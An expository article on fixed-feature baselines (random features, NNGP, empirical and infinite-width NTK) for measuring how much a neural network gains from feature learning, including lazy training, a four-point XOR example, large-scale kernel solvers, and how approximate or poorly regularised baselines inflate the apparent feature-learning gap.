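# Random feature models and kernel regression as baselines for what a trained neural network learns

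## What a fixed-feature baseline is and what it is compared with

A fixed-feature baseline is a model that researchers fit alongside a neural network to find out how much the network gained from training its inner layers. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, called its *features*, and predicts by taking a weighted sum of them. The weights in that sum are its *readout*. All the network's weights start out random, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them to lower the error on the training examples, so the features change along with the readout.

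Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, note that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, do reasonably well on small-image tasks even when only the last layer is trained. High test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that training improved the features. To measure how much accuracy the random starting features already provide, one freezes them, fits the best readout on top, and compares the result with the trained network. Any accuracy the trained network achieves beyond this baseline may be due to *feature learning*, meaning a change in the internal features caused by training.

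Freezing a two-layer network at initialization in different ways gives four different baselines, which can produce completely different results on the same task.

### Features, kernels and ridge regression

A model computes a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ from an input $x$ and predicts $f(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x)$, where $w$ is the vector of readout weights. In *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, Cui (2024) divides much of machine learning into methods that use a ready-made $\varphi$ and methods, such as neural networks, in which $\varphi$ has adjustable parameters of its own. If $\varphi$ is fixed, finding $w$ is linear regression, however nonlinear the features are in $x$.

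With more features than training examples, many choices of $w$ reproduce the labels perfectly. Ridge regression picks one by adding a penalty on the size of $w$. Given $n$ training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - w\cdot\varphi(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

The solution is $w = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y$, where row $i$ of the matrix $Z$ holds the features of example $i$.

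A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and equals the inner product of their features: $k(x,x') = \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$. A line of matrix algebra rewrites the ridge solution so that the features appear only through the kernel:

$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

Here $K$ is the $n\times n$ table of similarities between training examples, and $k(x)$ lists the similarities between the new input and each training example. This is *kernel ridge regression*. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities in $k(x)$, with weights chosen to fit the training labels, subject to shrinkage controlled by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the shrinkage disappears and, if $K$ is invertible, the fitted function matches every training label. The kernel form gives exactly the same predictions as the feature form and is useful because $K$ stays $n\times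 n$ even with infinitely many features, as in two of the four baselines.

A *random feature model* draws its features at random, never changes them, and fits only the readout. Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced the idea in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* to save computing time. They started from a kernel they wanted to use, drew a modest number of random features whose inner products approximated it, and ran a fast linear method on those features. Their method did not involve neural networks, but Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* that a random feature model can be viewed as a two-layer network with its first layer held fixed. People who study feature learning therefore start from a network instead of a kernel, and use whatever its untrained layers compute as the random features.

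### Four baselines from one network

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x), \qquad \sigma(u)=\max(u,0).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors $a_j$ are the inner weights and the numbers $b_j$ are the readout. Both start as independent Gaussian draws with variance 1. The number $m$ is the *width*.

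The simplest baseline fixes the $a_j$ and trains only the $b_j$. The features are the neuron outputs $\sigma(a_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$, so this is a random feature model, and its kernel is the average of $\sigma(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x')$ over the $m$ neurons.

Now let the width grow. By the law of large numbers the average settles down to an expectation, and the kernel stops depending on the particular draw. For ReLU neurons it has a closed form. With $\omega$ for the angle between $x$ and $x'$,

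$$k_{\mathrm{NNGP}}(x,x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi}\big[\sin\omega + (\pi-\omega)\cos\omega\big].$$

NNGP stands for neural network Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. In the 1994 technical report *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Radford Neal showed that an infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process. Arora and colleagues credit him with the first link between infinite networks and kernel methods. The NNGP kernel is the covariance of this process. Regression with this kernel gives the prediction of an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer is trained, averaged over random initializations.

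The third baseline lets all the weights move, but replaces the network by a straight-line approximation. Collect every weight into one vector $\theta$, with starting value $\theta_0$. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This *linearised network* is still a curved function of $x$, often a very complicated one. It is linear only in the weights. Apart from the constant first term, then, it is another fixed-feature model, and its features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, one feature per weight. The corresponding kernel is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, or empirical NTK. For the two-layer network it has two parts:

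$$k(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_j \sigma(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x') \;+\; \frac1m\sum_j b_j^2\,(x\cdot x')\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x').$$

The sum on the left comes from the readout weights and is the random feature kernel again. The sum on the right comes from the inner weights. Its features are copies of the input that each neuron switches on or off, because $\sigma'$ is 1 where the neuron is active and 0 where it is not. So the linearised network has everything the readout-only model has, plus one extra feature for each inner weight. (Usage varies here. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, reserve the name "neural tangent" for the inner-weight part alone and treat the readout part separately.)

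Letting the width grow once more gives the fourth baseline, the *neural tangent kernel* proper, or NTK, which adds a simple term to the NNGP kernel:

$$k_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x,x') = k_{\mathrm{NNGP}}(x,x') + \frac{(x\cdot x')(\pi-\omega)}{2\pi}.$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the neural tangent kernel for networks of any depth. Their formula builds the kernel layer by layer. Each new layer multiplies the tangent kernel so far by the expected product of the new neurons' slopes $\sigma'$, then adds the NNGP kernel of the deeper network. The added term represents what the last layer can learn, and the multiplied term represents what the layers below can learn.

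| Baseline | Weights it fits | Width | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature model | Readout only | Finite | Outputs of the random neurons |
| NNGP kernel | Readout only | Infinite | The same, infinitely many |
| Linearised network (empirical NTK) | All, in the Taylor expansion | Finite | Gradients with respect to every weight |
| NTK | All, in the Taylor expansion | Infinite | The same, infinitely many |

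One detail trips people up. The linearised network keeps the constant term $f(x;\theta_0)$, the output of the untrained network, and plain kernel regression on the empirical NTK drops it. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, solved the linearised training exactly for squared error. Write $f_0$ for the initial output and $f_0(X)$ for its values on the training set. Training to the end gives

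$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y + \Big[f_0(x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1} f_0(X)\Big].$$

The term outside the brackets is kernel regression with no penalty. The bracketed term comes from the network's random initialisation and is zero at the training inputs but not elsewhere, so it adds noise to predictions at test inputs. The linearised network fits the shifted labels $y_i - f_0(x_i)$ and then adds $f_0$ back. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this a kernel method with an offset. At infinite width, the bracketed term averages to zero over random initialisations, so kernel regression gives the mean prediction of an ensemble of wide networks, and individual networks scatter around that mean.

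The usual remedy is to make the network's initial output zero or close to zero. Chizat and colleagues pair each neuron with a copy whose readout weight has the opposite sign, or subtract the untrained network's output. Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small constant, 0.05 in their image experiments. Without such a step, a comparison between a network and its own tangent kernel mixes the effect of training the features with the effect of an initial offset that only one of them has.

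### Why very wide networks stay close to their linearisation

A Taylor expansion is good near the starting point, and there is no obvious reason why a network should still be near its starting point when training ends. For very wide networks it is, and a rough count shows why. With the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front, each weight has a gradient of order $1/\sqrt m$. Suppose each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, all in helpful directions. There are of order $m$ weights, so the output changes by $m \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1$, which is enough to fit the labels. The error in the Taylor expansion comes from curvature. Each neuron contributes a curvature of order $1/\sqrt m$ times its squared movement $1/m$, and over $m$ neurons this adds up to $1/\sqrt m$. As the width grows, the useful change stays the same size and the error goes to zero. Each neuron's own output also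 moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, so the features hardly change at all. (The count assumes a smooth $\sigma$. For ReLU the proofs need more work.)

Lee and colleagues turned this into a theorem for squared error. The theorem assumes that the training set is fixed, that the NTK matrix on it has no zero eigenvalue, and that the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Then, with probability approaching 1 as the width $m$ grows, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training. The learning rate has to be small because each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the linearised model's error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue, that part of the error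 grows with every step, and the weights can move far from their initial values. Fixing the training set also matters, because in the same team's experiments the discrepancy shrank with width but grew with the number of examples.

Chizat and colleagues named this behaviour *lazy training* and argued that width is not really its cause. What matters is scale. Take any smooth model whose output starts at zero, and multiply the output by a large number $\alpha$. The weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to fit the labels, and over so short a distance the gradients barely change. Their criterion for squared error is that

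$$\|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $D f_0$ and $D^2 f_0$ are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its weights at the start. In words, the loss should fall a long way before the gradients have had time to change. Wide networks with the $1/\sqrt m$ factor meet the criterion without anybody intending it. Replace that factor by $1/m$ and they no longer do: each weight now has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and features keep changing however wide the network gets. So "infinitely wide" does not by itself mean "fixed features", although authors sometimes write as if it did.

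The same paper shows the difference in an experiment. A teacher network with three neurons generated the labels, and a larger student network learned from them. In a two-dimensional version with small initial weights, the student's neurons turned during training until they lined up with the teacher's three directions. With large initial weights, they barely moved. Both students reached nearly zero training error. In 100 dimensions, with 50 student neurons and 1,000 examples, test error rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

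Researchers disagreed from the beginning about whether the networks used in practice train lazily. Lee and colleagues found that even a wide residual network (a common image architecture with shortcut connections between layers) closely matched its linearised model, and suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues accepted that wide networks can be lazy, but argued that the ones with good accuracy are far from the lazy regime.

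### An example with four points

A small problem shows what each baseline can and cannot do. It has four inputs, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each labeled with the product $x_1x_2$. The label is $+1$ when the two coordinates agree and $-1$ when they differ, so it is the exclusive-or (XOR) function up to a sign.

Suppose the inner weights point along the axes, so that the features are $\sigma(x_1)$, $\sigma(-x_1)$, $\sigma(x_2)$ and $\sigma(-x_2)$. Each feature depends on one coordinate, so any readout produces an additive function $g(x_1)+h(x_2)$. Over the four points, $x_1x_2$ is uncorrelated with any function of $x_1$ alone or of $x_2$ alone, so the mean squared error is $1$ plus the mean square of $g+h$. The best readout is therefore zero at all four points, and neither more data nor a better solver would bring the error below 1.

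Now point the weights along the diagonals instead. The features are $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, $\sigma(-x_1-x_2)$, $\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ and $\sigma(x_2-x_1)$. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=|u|$, readout weights of $\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12$ give

$$\frac{|x_1+x_2| - |x_1-x_2|}{2} = x_1x_2$$

on all four points, and the error is 0. The two models have the same number of neurons and the same fitting procedure, and differ only in where their features point.

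Gradient descent can move the weights from the axes to the diagonals. We give each axis direction two neurons, with readouts $+b$ and $-b$, so that the output starts at zero, and we omit the factor $1/\sqrt m$. The neuron with weights $(1,0)$ is active on $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and training on these points pushes its weights towards $(1,\varepsilon)$ if its readout is positive and towards $(1,-\varepsilon)$ if it is negative. The other neurons tilt correspondingly, and the network's output becomes $4b\varepsilon\,x_1x_2$, which fits the labels when $4b\varepsilon=1$. If $b$ starts at 1, a tilt of about 14 degrees is enough. If $b$ starts at 10, the neurons turn by less than 2 degrees and the fit is just as exact, which is a small example of lazy training. If weights and readouts both start small, for example at 0.1, the neurons rotate all the way to the diagonals and then grow longer along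 them.

In the lazy case, the network can fit a function that the axis features cannot express, even though its neurons barely turn, because the linearised network has more features than the readout-only model. The inner weights of the neuron at $(1,0)$ supply the feature "$x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive, otherwise 0", and those of the neuron at $(-1,0)$ supply "$x_2$ if $x_1$ is negative, otherwise 0". Subtracting the second from the first gives $x_1x_2$. With the same starting weights, the readout-only baseline therefore has an error of 1 and the linearised baseline has an error of 0.

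For a neuron with weights $(a_1,a_2)$, the overlap between its output and the XOR label is proportional to the smaller of $|a_1|$ and $|a_2|$. This is zero only when the weights lie exactly on an axis, which has probability zero under a Gaussian draw. In the infinite-width limit, the label pattern is an eigenvector of both kernel matrices on the four points, with eigenvalue $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$ for the NNGP kernel and $2-2/\pi\approx1.36$ for the NTK. Both eigenvalues are positive, so both kernels fit the labels exactly in the limit of zero penalty. In two dimensions, a few dozen random directions are enough to include some close to the diagonals. They no longer cover the possible directions this well in high dimension, and fixed-feature models can perform poorly there.

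Jacot and colleagues used the same target, $x_1x_2$, with Gaussian inputs and a deeper network, to track how the tangent kernel changed during training. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in a network of width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

### The feature-learning gap

Comparing a network with a baseline comes down to subtracting two test errors. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, define the *feature-learning gap* at training-set size $n$ as

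$$\Delta(n) = \mathcal E\big(\hat f_{\mathrm{kernel}};\,n\big) - \mathcal E\big(f_{\mathrm{trained}};\,n\big),$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the expected error on fresh data and both models see the same $n$ examples. A positive gap means that the trained network did better. Their baseline is regression on the network's NTK with no penalty, but the same subtraction makes sense for any of the four baselines, and one has to say which. In the four-point example the gap is 1 against the readout-only model and 0 against the linearised network, for a single trained network with a single set of final weights.

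Comparing a finite network with the infinite-width NTK changes two things at once, because the baseline has fixed features and its kernel has no randomness. The empirical NTK of the same network at its starting weights better isolates the effect of fixing the features. Lee and colleagues found that it predicts the training of a finite network more accurately than the infinite-width kernel does. However, it depends on a single random draw of the starting weights, which can be a poor one if the network is narrow. The gap between a narrow network and its empirical NTK may therefore be due more to the draw than to the features the network learned in training.

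The gap measures a difference in error, not how far the features moved. Göring and colleagues stress this distinction, which they tested by training networks on real labels and on randomly shuffled ones, where there is nothing to generalise. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the amount of change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish the two cases. Features can change a lot while a network memorises noise. A network can also generalise well while its features barely change, if its starting kernel already suits the task. A gap near zero is therefore compatible with large changes in the features. It shows only that those changes did not improve accuracy over this baseline at this number of examples.

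## How the baselines are fitted, and how a poor fit distorts the comparison

The feature-learning gap includes any error made in computing the kernel's predictions. The formula for kernel ridge regression is short, but applying it to ordinary image datasets takes so much computation that researchers often use a less demanding method instead. These methods usually predict worse, which makes the trained network appear to have learned more.

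### The exact solve

To fit the baseline exactly, one computes the kernel for every pair of training examples to form the matrix $K$, adds the penalty $\lambda$ to its diagonal, and solves $(K+\lambda I)\alpha = y$ for the coefficients $\alpha$ that weight the similarities. The standard method is Cholesky factorisation, which writes $K+\lambda I$ as a triangular matrix times its transpose. This leaves two triangular systems, each of which can be solved one unknown at a time.

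With ten classes, $y$ becomes a table with one column per class. Arora and colleagues put 0.9 in the column of the correct class and −0.1 in the other nine, and predicted the class with the largest output. The same factorisation can be used to solve for all ten columns.

The matrix has $n^2$ entries of 8 bytes each in double precision, and factorising it takes about $n^3/3$ operations. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this comes to 20 GB and about $4\times10^{13}$ operations, which one large machine can do in minutes. Five million images would need 200 TB and $4\times10^{19}$ operations. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked at this size in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. Because the matrix is symmetric, they stored only half of it, which still took about 100 TB of disk, divided into some 500,000 blocks.

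### Why the kernel entries can cost more than the solve

All of this assumes that $K$ has already been computed. For a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two images, Adlam and colleagues put the time to compute the whole CIFAR-10 matrix at less than one GPU minute. For the Myrtle kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide ten-layer convolutional network with pooling, they put it at around 300 GPU hours. The Myrtle kernel cuts the test error from around 40% to around 10%, so the Gaussian kernel is not an adequate substitute for it.

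Pooling makes convolutional kernels slow to compute. A convolutional network produces a feature map with one set of features for each position in the image, and computing its infinite-width kernel requires similarities between positions in one image and positions in the other. If the readout has separate weights for every position, only similarities between matching positions are needed, such as top left with top left. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so each pair of images needs 1,024 similarities per layer. With global average pooling, the network averages the last feature map over all positions before the readout. The inner product of two such averages includes every pairing of a position in one image with a position in the other, which requires about a million similarities.

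The 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, so each layer involves about $1.3\times10^{15}$ position pairs. That is already thirty times the number of operations in the entire Cholesky solve, and each position pair takes several operations. The computation also grows with the fourth power of the image's side length. Adlam and colleagues calculate that an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution would need $7^4 = 2{,}401$ times as much computation as a CIFAR-10 image.

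Some design choices reduce the computation somewhat. The Myrtle network halves the resolution of its feature maps twice, and each halving leaves a sixteenth of the position pairs. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) needed about 1,200 GPU hours in double precision to compute the kernel of a network that pools only at the end, for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also note that the NNGP kernel needs about half as much memory and computation as the NTK.

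The computation needed for $K$ also limits tuning. Changing $\lambda$ takes little computation once $K$ exists, but changing the depth or activation function means computing $K$ again. Adlam and colleagues therefore chose the details of their tuned Myrtle architecture on a subset of 1,280 training images. To check whether small subsets are a good guide, they compared the test errors of different settings on a protein dataset, using 100 and then 2,000 training examples, and found a correlation of 0.92. This supports tuning on small subsets, though their final regressions used far more than 2,000 examples.

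### Solving the full system step by step

When the matrix is too big to factor, one can keep the original equations and improve a guess at $\alpha$ until it nearly satisfies them. The usual algorithm is *conjugate gradients*. Each step multiplies the matrix by one vector, which takes about $2n^2$ operations, and after $t$ steps the guess is the best in a $t$-dimensional space of candidates. For five million examples, a thousand steps would take about $5\times10^{16}$ operations, some 800 times fewer than the factorisation.

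The number of steps depends on the *condition number* $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $K+\lambda I$ to the smallest. It is proportional to $\kappa$ for plain gradient descent and to $\sqrt\kappa$ for conjugate gradients. If $\kappa$ is a million, reducing the error tenfold takes about 2.3 million steps of gradient descent, and at most about 1,500 of conjugate gradients. A *preconditioner*, a rough inverse of the matrix that is quick to compute, reduces the number further. The solver multiplies by it at every step, which lowers the effective $\kappa$. Adlam and colleagues built theirs from a partial Cholesky factorisation and found it critical for convergence with neural kernels.

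Most large-scale solvers save memory by recomputing the kernel entries whenever they need them. This works well with a Gaussian kernel, but recomputing a neural kernel would take hundreds of GPU hours at every step. Adlam and colleagues therefore computed the matrix once, stored it, and had many machines each multiply its own blocks of it by the current vector.

Block coordinate descent also works on the full equations. It solves exactly for a few thousand coefficients at a time while holding the rest fixed, so it needs only a narrow strip of the matrix at once. In *Large Scale Kernel Learning using Block Coordinate Descent*, Tu, Roelofs and colleagues (2016) used this method to solve a full kernel problem with two million examples in hours, on a cluster of up to 128 machines. Their kernels were fast enough to recompute strip by strip.

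### Replacing the kernel with something smaller

The other way out is to change the equations. The *Nyström method* picks $r$ of the $n$ training examples as centres and lets the prediction use similarities to those centres only:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \alpha_j\, k(x, x_j), \qquad \big(K_{nr}^\top K_{nr} + \lambda K_{rr}\big)\,\alpha = K_{nr}^\top y .$$

Here $K_{nr}$ holds the similarities between all training examples and the centres, and $K_{rr}$ those among the centres. All $n$ labels still influence the fit, but there are only $r$ coefficients, and the cost drops from about $n^3$ to about $r^2n$. (Terminology is untidy here. Adlam and colleagues call this model "subset of regressors" and keep "Nyström" for a close relative that approximates the training matrix but uses the exact similarities for a new input.)

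The number of centres needed depends on the data and on how one picks them. Write $\ell_i$ for the $i$-th diagonal entry of $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which measures how much example $i$ influences its own prediction. The sum of the $\ell_i$ is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the penalty. *Pack only the essentials* (2026) reviews the main results. If one picks centres uniformly at random, the number needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $n$ times the largest $\ell_i$, which can approach $n$ itself when the examples have little in common. If one picks influential examples more often, a number proportional to the effective dimension is enough. But computing the $\ell_i$ exactly takes about as much computation as the full regression, so in practice most people pick uniformly.

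A cruder method cuts the training set into blocks of size $r$ and sets the similarity between examples in different blocks to zero. This is equivalent to fitting a separate regression on each block and combining the predictions. Fitting again takes about $r^2n$ operations, but each regression uses only $r$ labels. The *Bayesian committee machine* splits the data in the same way and combines the predictions as though the blocks were independent evidence.

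Rahimi and Recht's random features replace the kernel with an average over $D$ random draws, where each draw $\omega$ supplies one feature $\varphi(x,\omega)$:

$$k(x,x') \approx \frac1D \sum_{j=1}^D \varphi(x,\omega_j)\,\varphi(x',\omega_j).$$

For a Gaussian kernel, random Fourier features take the form $\varphi(x,\omega)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega\cdot x+b)$, where $\omega$ is Gaussian and $b$ is a random phase. The error of an average of $D$ independent draws shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$, so cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many features. Tu and colleagues compared random features with the Nyström method on speech, text and image data. They found that Nyström generally predicted better for the same number of features, although its solver could need many more iterations. One reason to expect better predictions is that Nyström centres come from the data, whereas random features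 are drawn independently of the data.

The Fourier recipe doesn't apply to neural kernels because they don't depend only on $x-x'$. One can use random neurons for the NNGP kernel, but the NTK is harder because its formula multiplies two kernels at every layer, and the features of a product are all the pairwise products of the features. A thousand features for each factor give a million for the product, and the number multiplies again at the next layer. *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Han, Avron and colleagues, 2021) limits the number of features by *sketching*, which assigns each feature at random to one of a limited number of bins, gives it a random sign, and adds up each bin. Sketching preserves inner products on average, and a fast Fourier transform can compute the sketch of all the pairwise products without listing them. Han and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 17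 times over the exact kernel on large datasets with no loss of accuracy. Their construction is for fully connected networks, whose exact kernels already took the least compute.

Adlam and colleagues measured how much accuracy such approximations lose with a good convolutional kernel, the Myrtle NTK. They used 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, and compared conjugate gradients on the full matrix with Nyström, subset of regressors, the block-diagonal split and the Bayesian committee machine. All four approximations improved as the rank or block size grew, and Nyström and subset of regressors did best. At a rank or block size of 50,000, close to the largest system an ordinary machine can factor, all four were still much less accurate than the full solve. The 50,000 centres were picked uniformly and made up only 3% of the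 training set, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap. But accuracy was still rising with rank, so the approximate results understate the kernel's accuracy.

### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

FALKON, which Alessandro Rudi, Luigi Carratino and Lorenzo Rosasco introduced in 2017, combines the two approaches by solving the Nyström equations with preconditioned conjugate gradients. Its preconditioner is an $r\times r$ matrix for $r$ centres, and memory runs out at around 100,000 centres. The EigenPro family uses stochastic gradient descent on small batches of examples and reduces the largest eigenvalues so that it can take larger steps.

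*BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, 2026) removes FALKON's memory limit by dividing the centres into blocks and building a separate small preconditioner for each. Memory use then depends on the block size, not the total number of centres. The paper's test on Higgs, a dataset of about ten million particle collisions, measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Increasing the number of centres from 200,000 to 3.2 million raised the AUC from 0.8232 to 0.8277 and the training time from under one hour to almost fifteen hours.

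They also timed three other recent solvers on the same hardware. EigenPro 4 (2025) is the newest EigenPro solver. Joker (2025) uses block coordinate descent with random Fourier features, and ASkotch (2026) applies an accelerated block method to the full system. SVHN, in the last column, is a dataset of house-number photographs in ten classes.

| Solver | Equations | Time on Higgs | AUC on Higgs | Accuracy on SVHN |
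|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALKON | Nyström | 7 min | 0.8194 | 80.4% |
| EigenPro 4 | Nyström | 4 h | 0.8104 | 77.8% |
| Joker | Random Fourier features | 47 min | 0.8200 | 76.7% |
| ASkotch | Full system | 4 h | 0.8237 | 79.9% |
| BLOKS | Nyström | 2 h | 0.8254 | 80.2% |

The SVHN column is the most worrying for measuring feature learning. Vitale and colleagues tuned each method separately and gave all of them except ASkotch the same number of parameters, yet the accuracies differ by almost four percentage points. The gap between a trained network and "kernel regression on SVHN" would therefore be almost four points larger with Joker as the baseline than with FALKON.

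Pooled convolutional kernels still take a lot of compute, even with the new solvers. These solvers recompute kernel entries as they go, and their benchmarks use simple kernels with a bandwidth to tune. A Nyström model needs only $nr$ entries, while the full matrix has $n^2/2$ distinct ones, so using 100,000 centres for five million images would reduce the number of entries by a factor of 25. Adlam and colleagues considered FALKON and EigenPro for this reason, but found that high accuracy required the full kernel at high precision.

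### Penalty, precision and conditioning

Even a baseline that somebody solves exactly can do badly if the settings are wrong. The most important is the size of the penalty. Lee and colleagues write the matrix as

$$K + \varepsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)}{n}\,I ,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(K)/n$ is the average of the diagonal entries. Multiplying the kernel by a constant then leaves the predictions unchanged, so the same $\varepsilon$ means the same thing for different architectures. They tried $\varepsilon = 0$ and fourteen values between $10^{-7}$ and 100, and kept the one with the best accuracy on 5,000 validation images. With this tuning the NNGP kernel usually beat the NTK, even though it corresponds to training only the last layer. Lee and colleagues stress that both the tuning and sufficient numerical precision were crucial for comparing the two kernels accurately.

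The penalty behaves much like stopping training early. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $s$, ridge regression fits a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the label pattern. Gradient descent with very small steps, stopped at time $t$, fits a fraction $1-e^{-st}$. Both fractions are close to 1 for large $s$. For small $s$ they are about $s/\lambda$ and $st$, so they agree when $\lambda = 1/t$. In between they differ a little, and at $s=\lambda$ they are 0.50 and 0.63. Lee and colleagues found that the two methods match closely in practice for NTK regression on images, and that combining them usually gave the best validation result.

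Network training often stops when validation error is lowest, which is a form of regularisation. If the kernel baseline is fitted without a penalty, part of the gap between the two will come from the missing penalty and would remain even if the network's features had not changed during training. Göring and colleagues' definition uses regression with no penalty, so the network it compares with should be trained to zero training error.

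Precision matters because computers round numbers. Single precision (float32) has a relative error of about $10^{-7}$ and double precision (float64) about $2\times10^{-16}$. Lee and colleagues model the rounding as a random symmetric matrix, with entries of size $\sigma$, that adds itself to $K$. Its most negative eigenvalue is about $-\sqrt{2n}\,\sigma$. In their experiments the small eigenvalues of neural kernels followed a power law, with the $i$-th about $Cn\,i^{-p}$, so the smallest is about $Cn^{1-p}$. Rounding noise overtakes it at a critical dataset size of

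$$n^* \approx \left(\frac{C}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)^{2/(2p-1)}, \qquad p>\tfrac12 .$$

Beyond a critical dataset size, the computed kernel matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which no true kernel matrix has, and the solve can fail or return nonsense. For kernels with global average pooling, whose eigenvalues fall quickly, the critical size is around 10,000 images in float32 and around $10^{10}$ in float64. CIFAR-10's size is between the two. The eigenvalues fall more slowly for kernels of fully connected networks and of convolutional networks without pooling, so float32 is enough for these kernels.

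A larger penalty keeps the matrix positive definite despite the noise, but it also suppresses whatever the small eigenvalues could have contributed to the predictions. With 50,000 images in float32, the noise reaches about $4\times10^{-5}$, and Lee and colleagues point out that Arora and colleagues used a penalty of almost the same size, $5\times10^{-5}$.

Pooling also slows iterative fitting. Averaging over positions preserves what images have in common and shrinks many of the differences between them, so a few of the kernel's eigenvalues dominate. Lee and colleagues cite a calculation by Lechao Xiao and co-workers showing that pooling increases the condition number at initialisation by a factor equal to the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Gradient descent then needs about a thousand times as many steps, and conjugate gradients about 32 times as many.

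Lee and colleagues used gradient descent to train a linearised network with pooling. After more than ten million steps, over a range of learning rates and penalties, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%, compared with 77% for the corresponding infinite-width kernel. A linearised network with far more weights than training images should be able to fit nearly all of them, so the low training accuracy shows that the optimiser had not finished. Judged by test accuracy alone, the result would have looked like a failure of the fixed features.

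### How much a poor baseline adds to the gap

If $\mathcal E_{\text{approx}}$ is the test error of an approximate or unfinished baseline and $\mathcal E_{\text{exact}}$ that of the properly solved kernel, then

$$\Delta_{\text{approx}} - \Delta_{\text{exact}} = \mathcal E_{\text{approx}} - \mathcal E_{\text{exact}} .$$

The trained network's error cancels. One can therefore measure the distortion without training any network, by fitting the baseline twice.

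In an appendix, Arora and colleagues compared exact convolutional NTKs with random features on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and cars. The random features were the gradients of randomly initialised networks with 128 channels per layer. For each depth, they sampled ten random networks and recorded the median accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Depth | Random features, no pooling | Exact kernel, no pooling | Random features, pooling | Exact kernel, pooling |
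|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.3% | 92.2% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 92.8% | 52.9% | 94.5% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 93.1% | 54.0% | 95.3% |
| 11 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 56.6% | 95.4% |
| 21 | 85.4% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 95.7% |

Without pooling, the random features score 4 to 7 points below the exact kernel. The same paper reports a similar gap, 5 to 6 points, between trained networks and exact kernels on all ten classes, so an approximation this poor could roughly double the apparent benefit of training. With pooling, at depths 4 to 11, the random features are barely better than guessing, while the exact kernel gets about 95%. Anyone who used them in place of the exact kernel would mistake about 40 points of approximation error for a benefit of feature learning.

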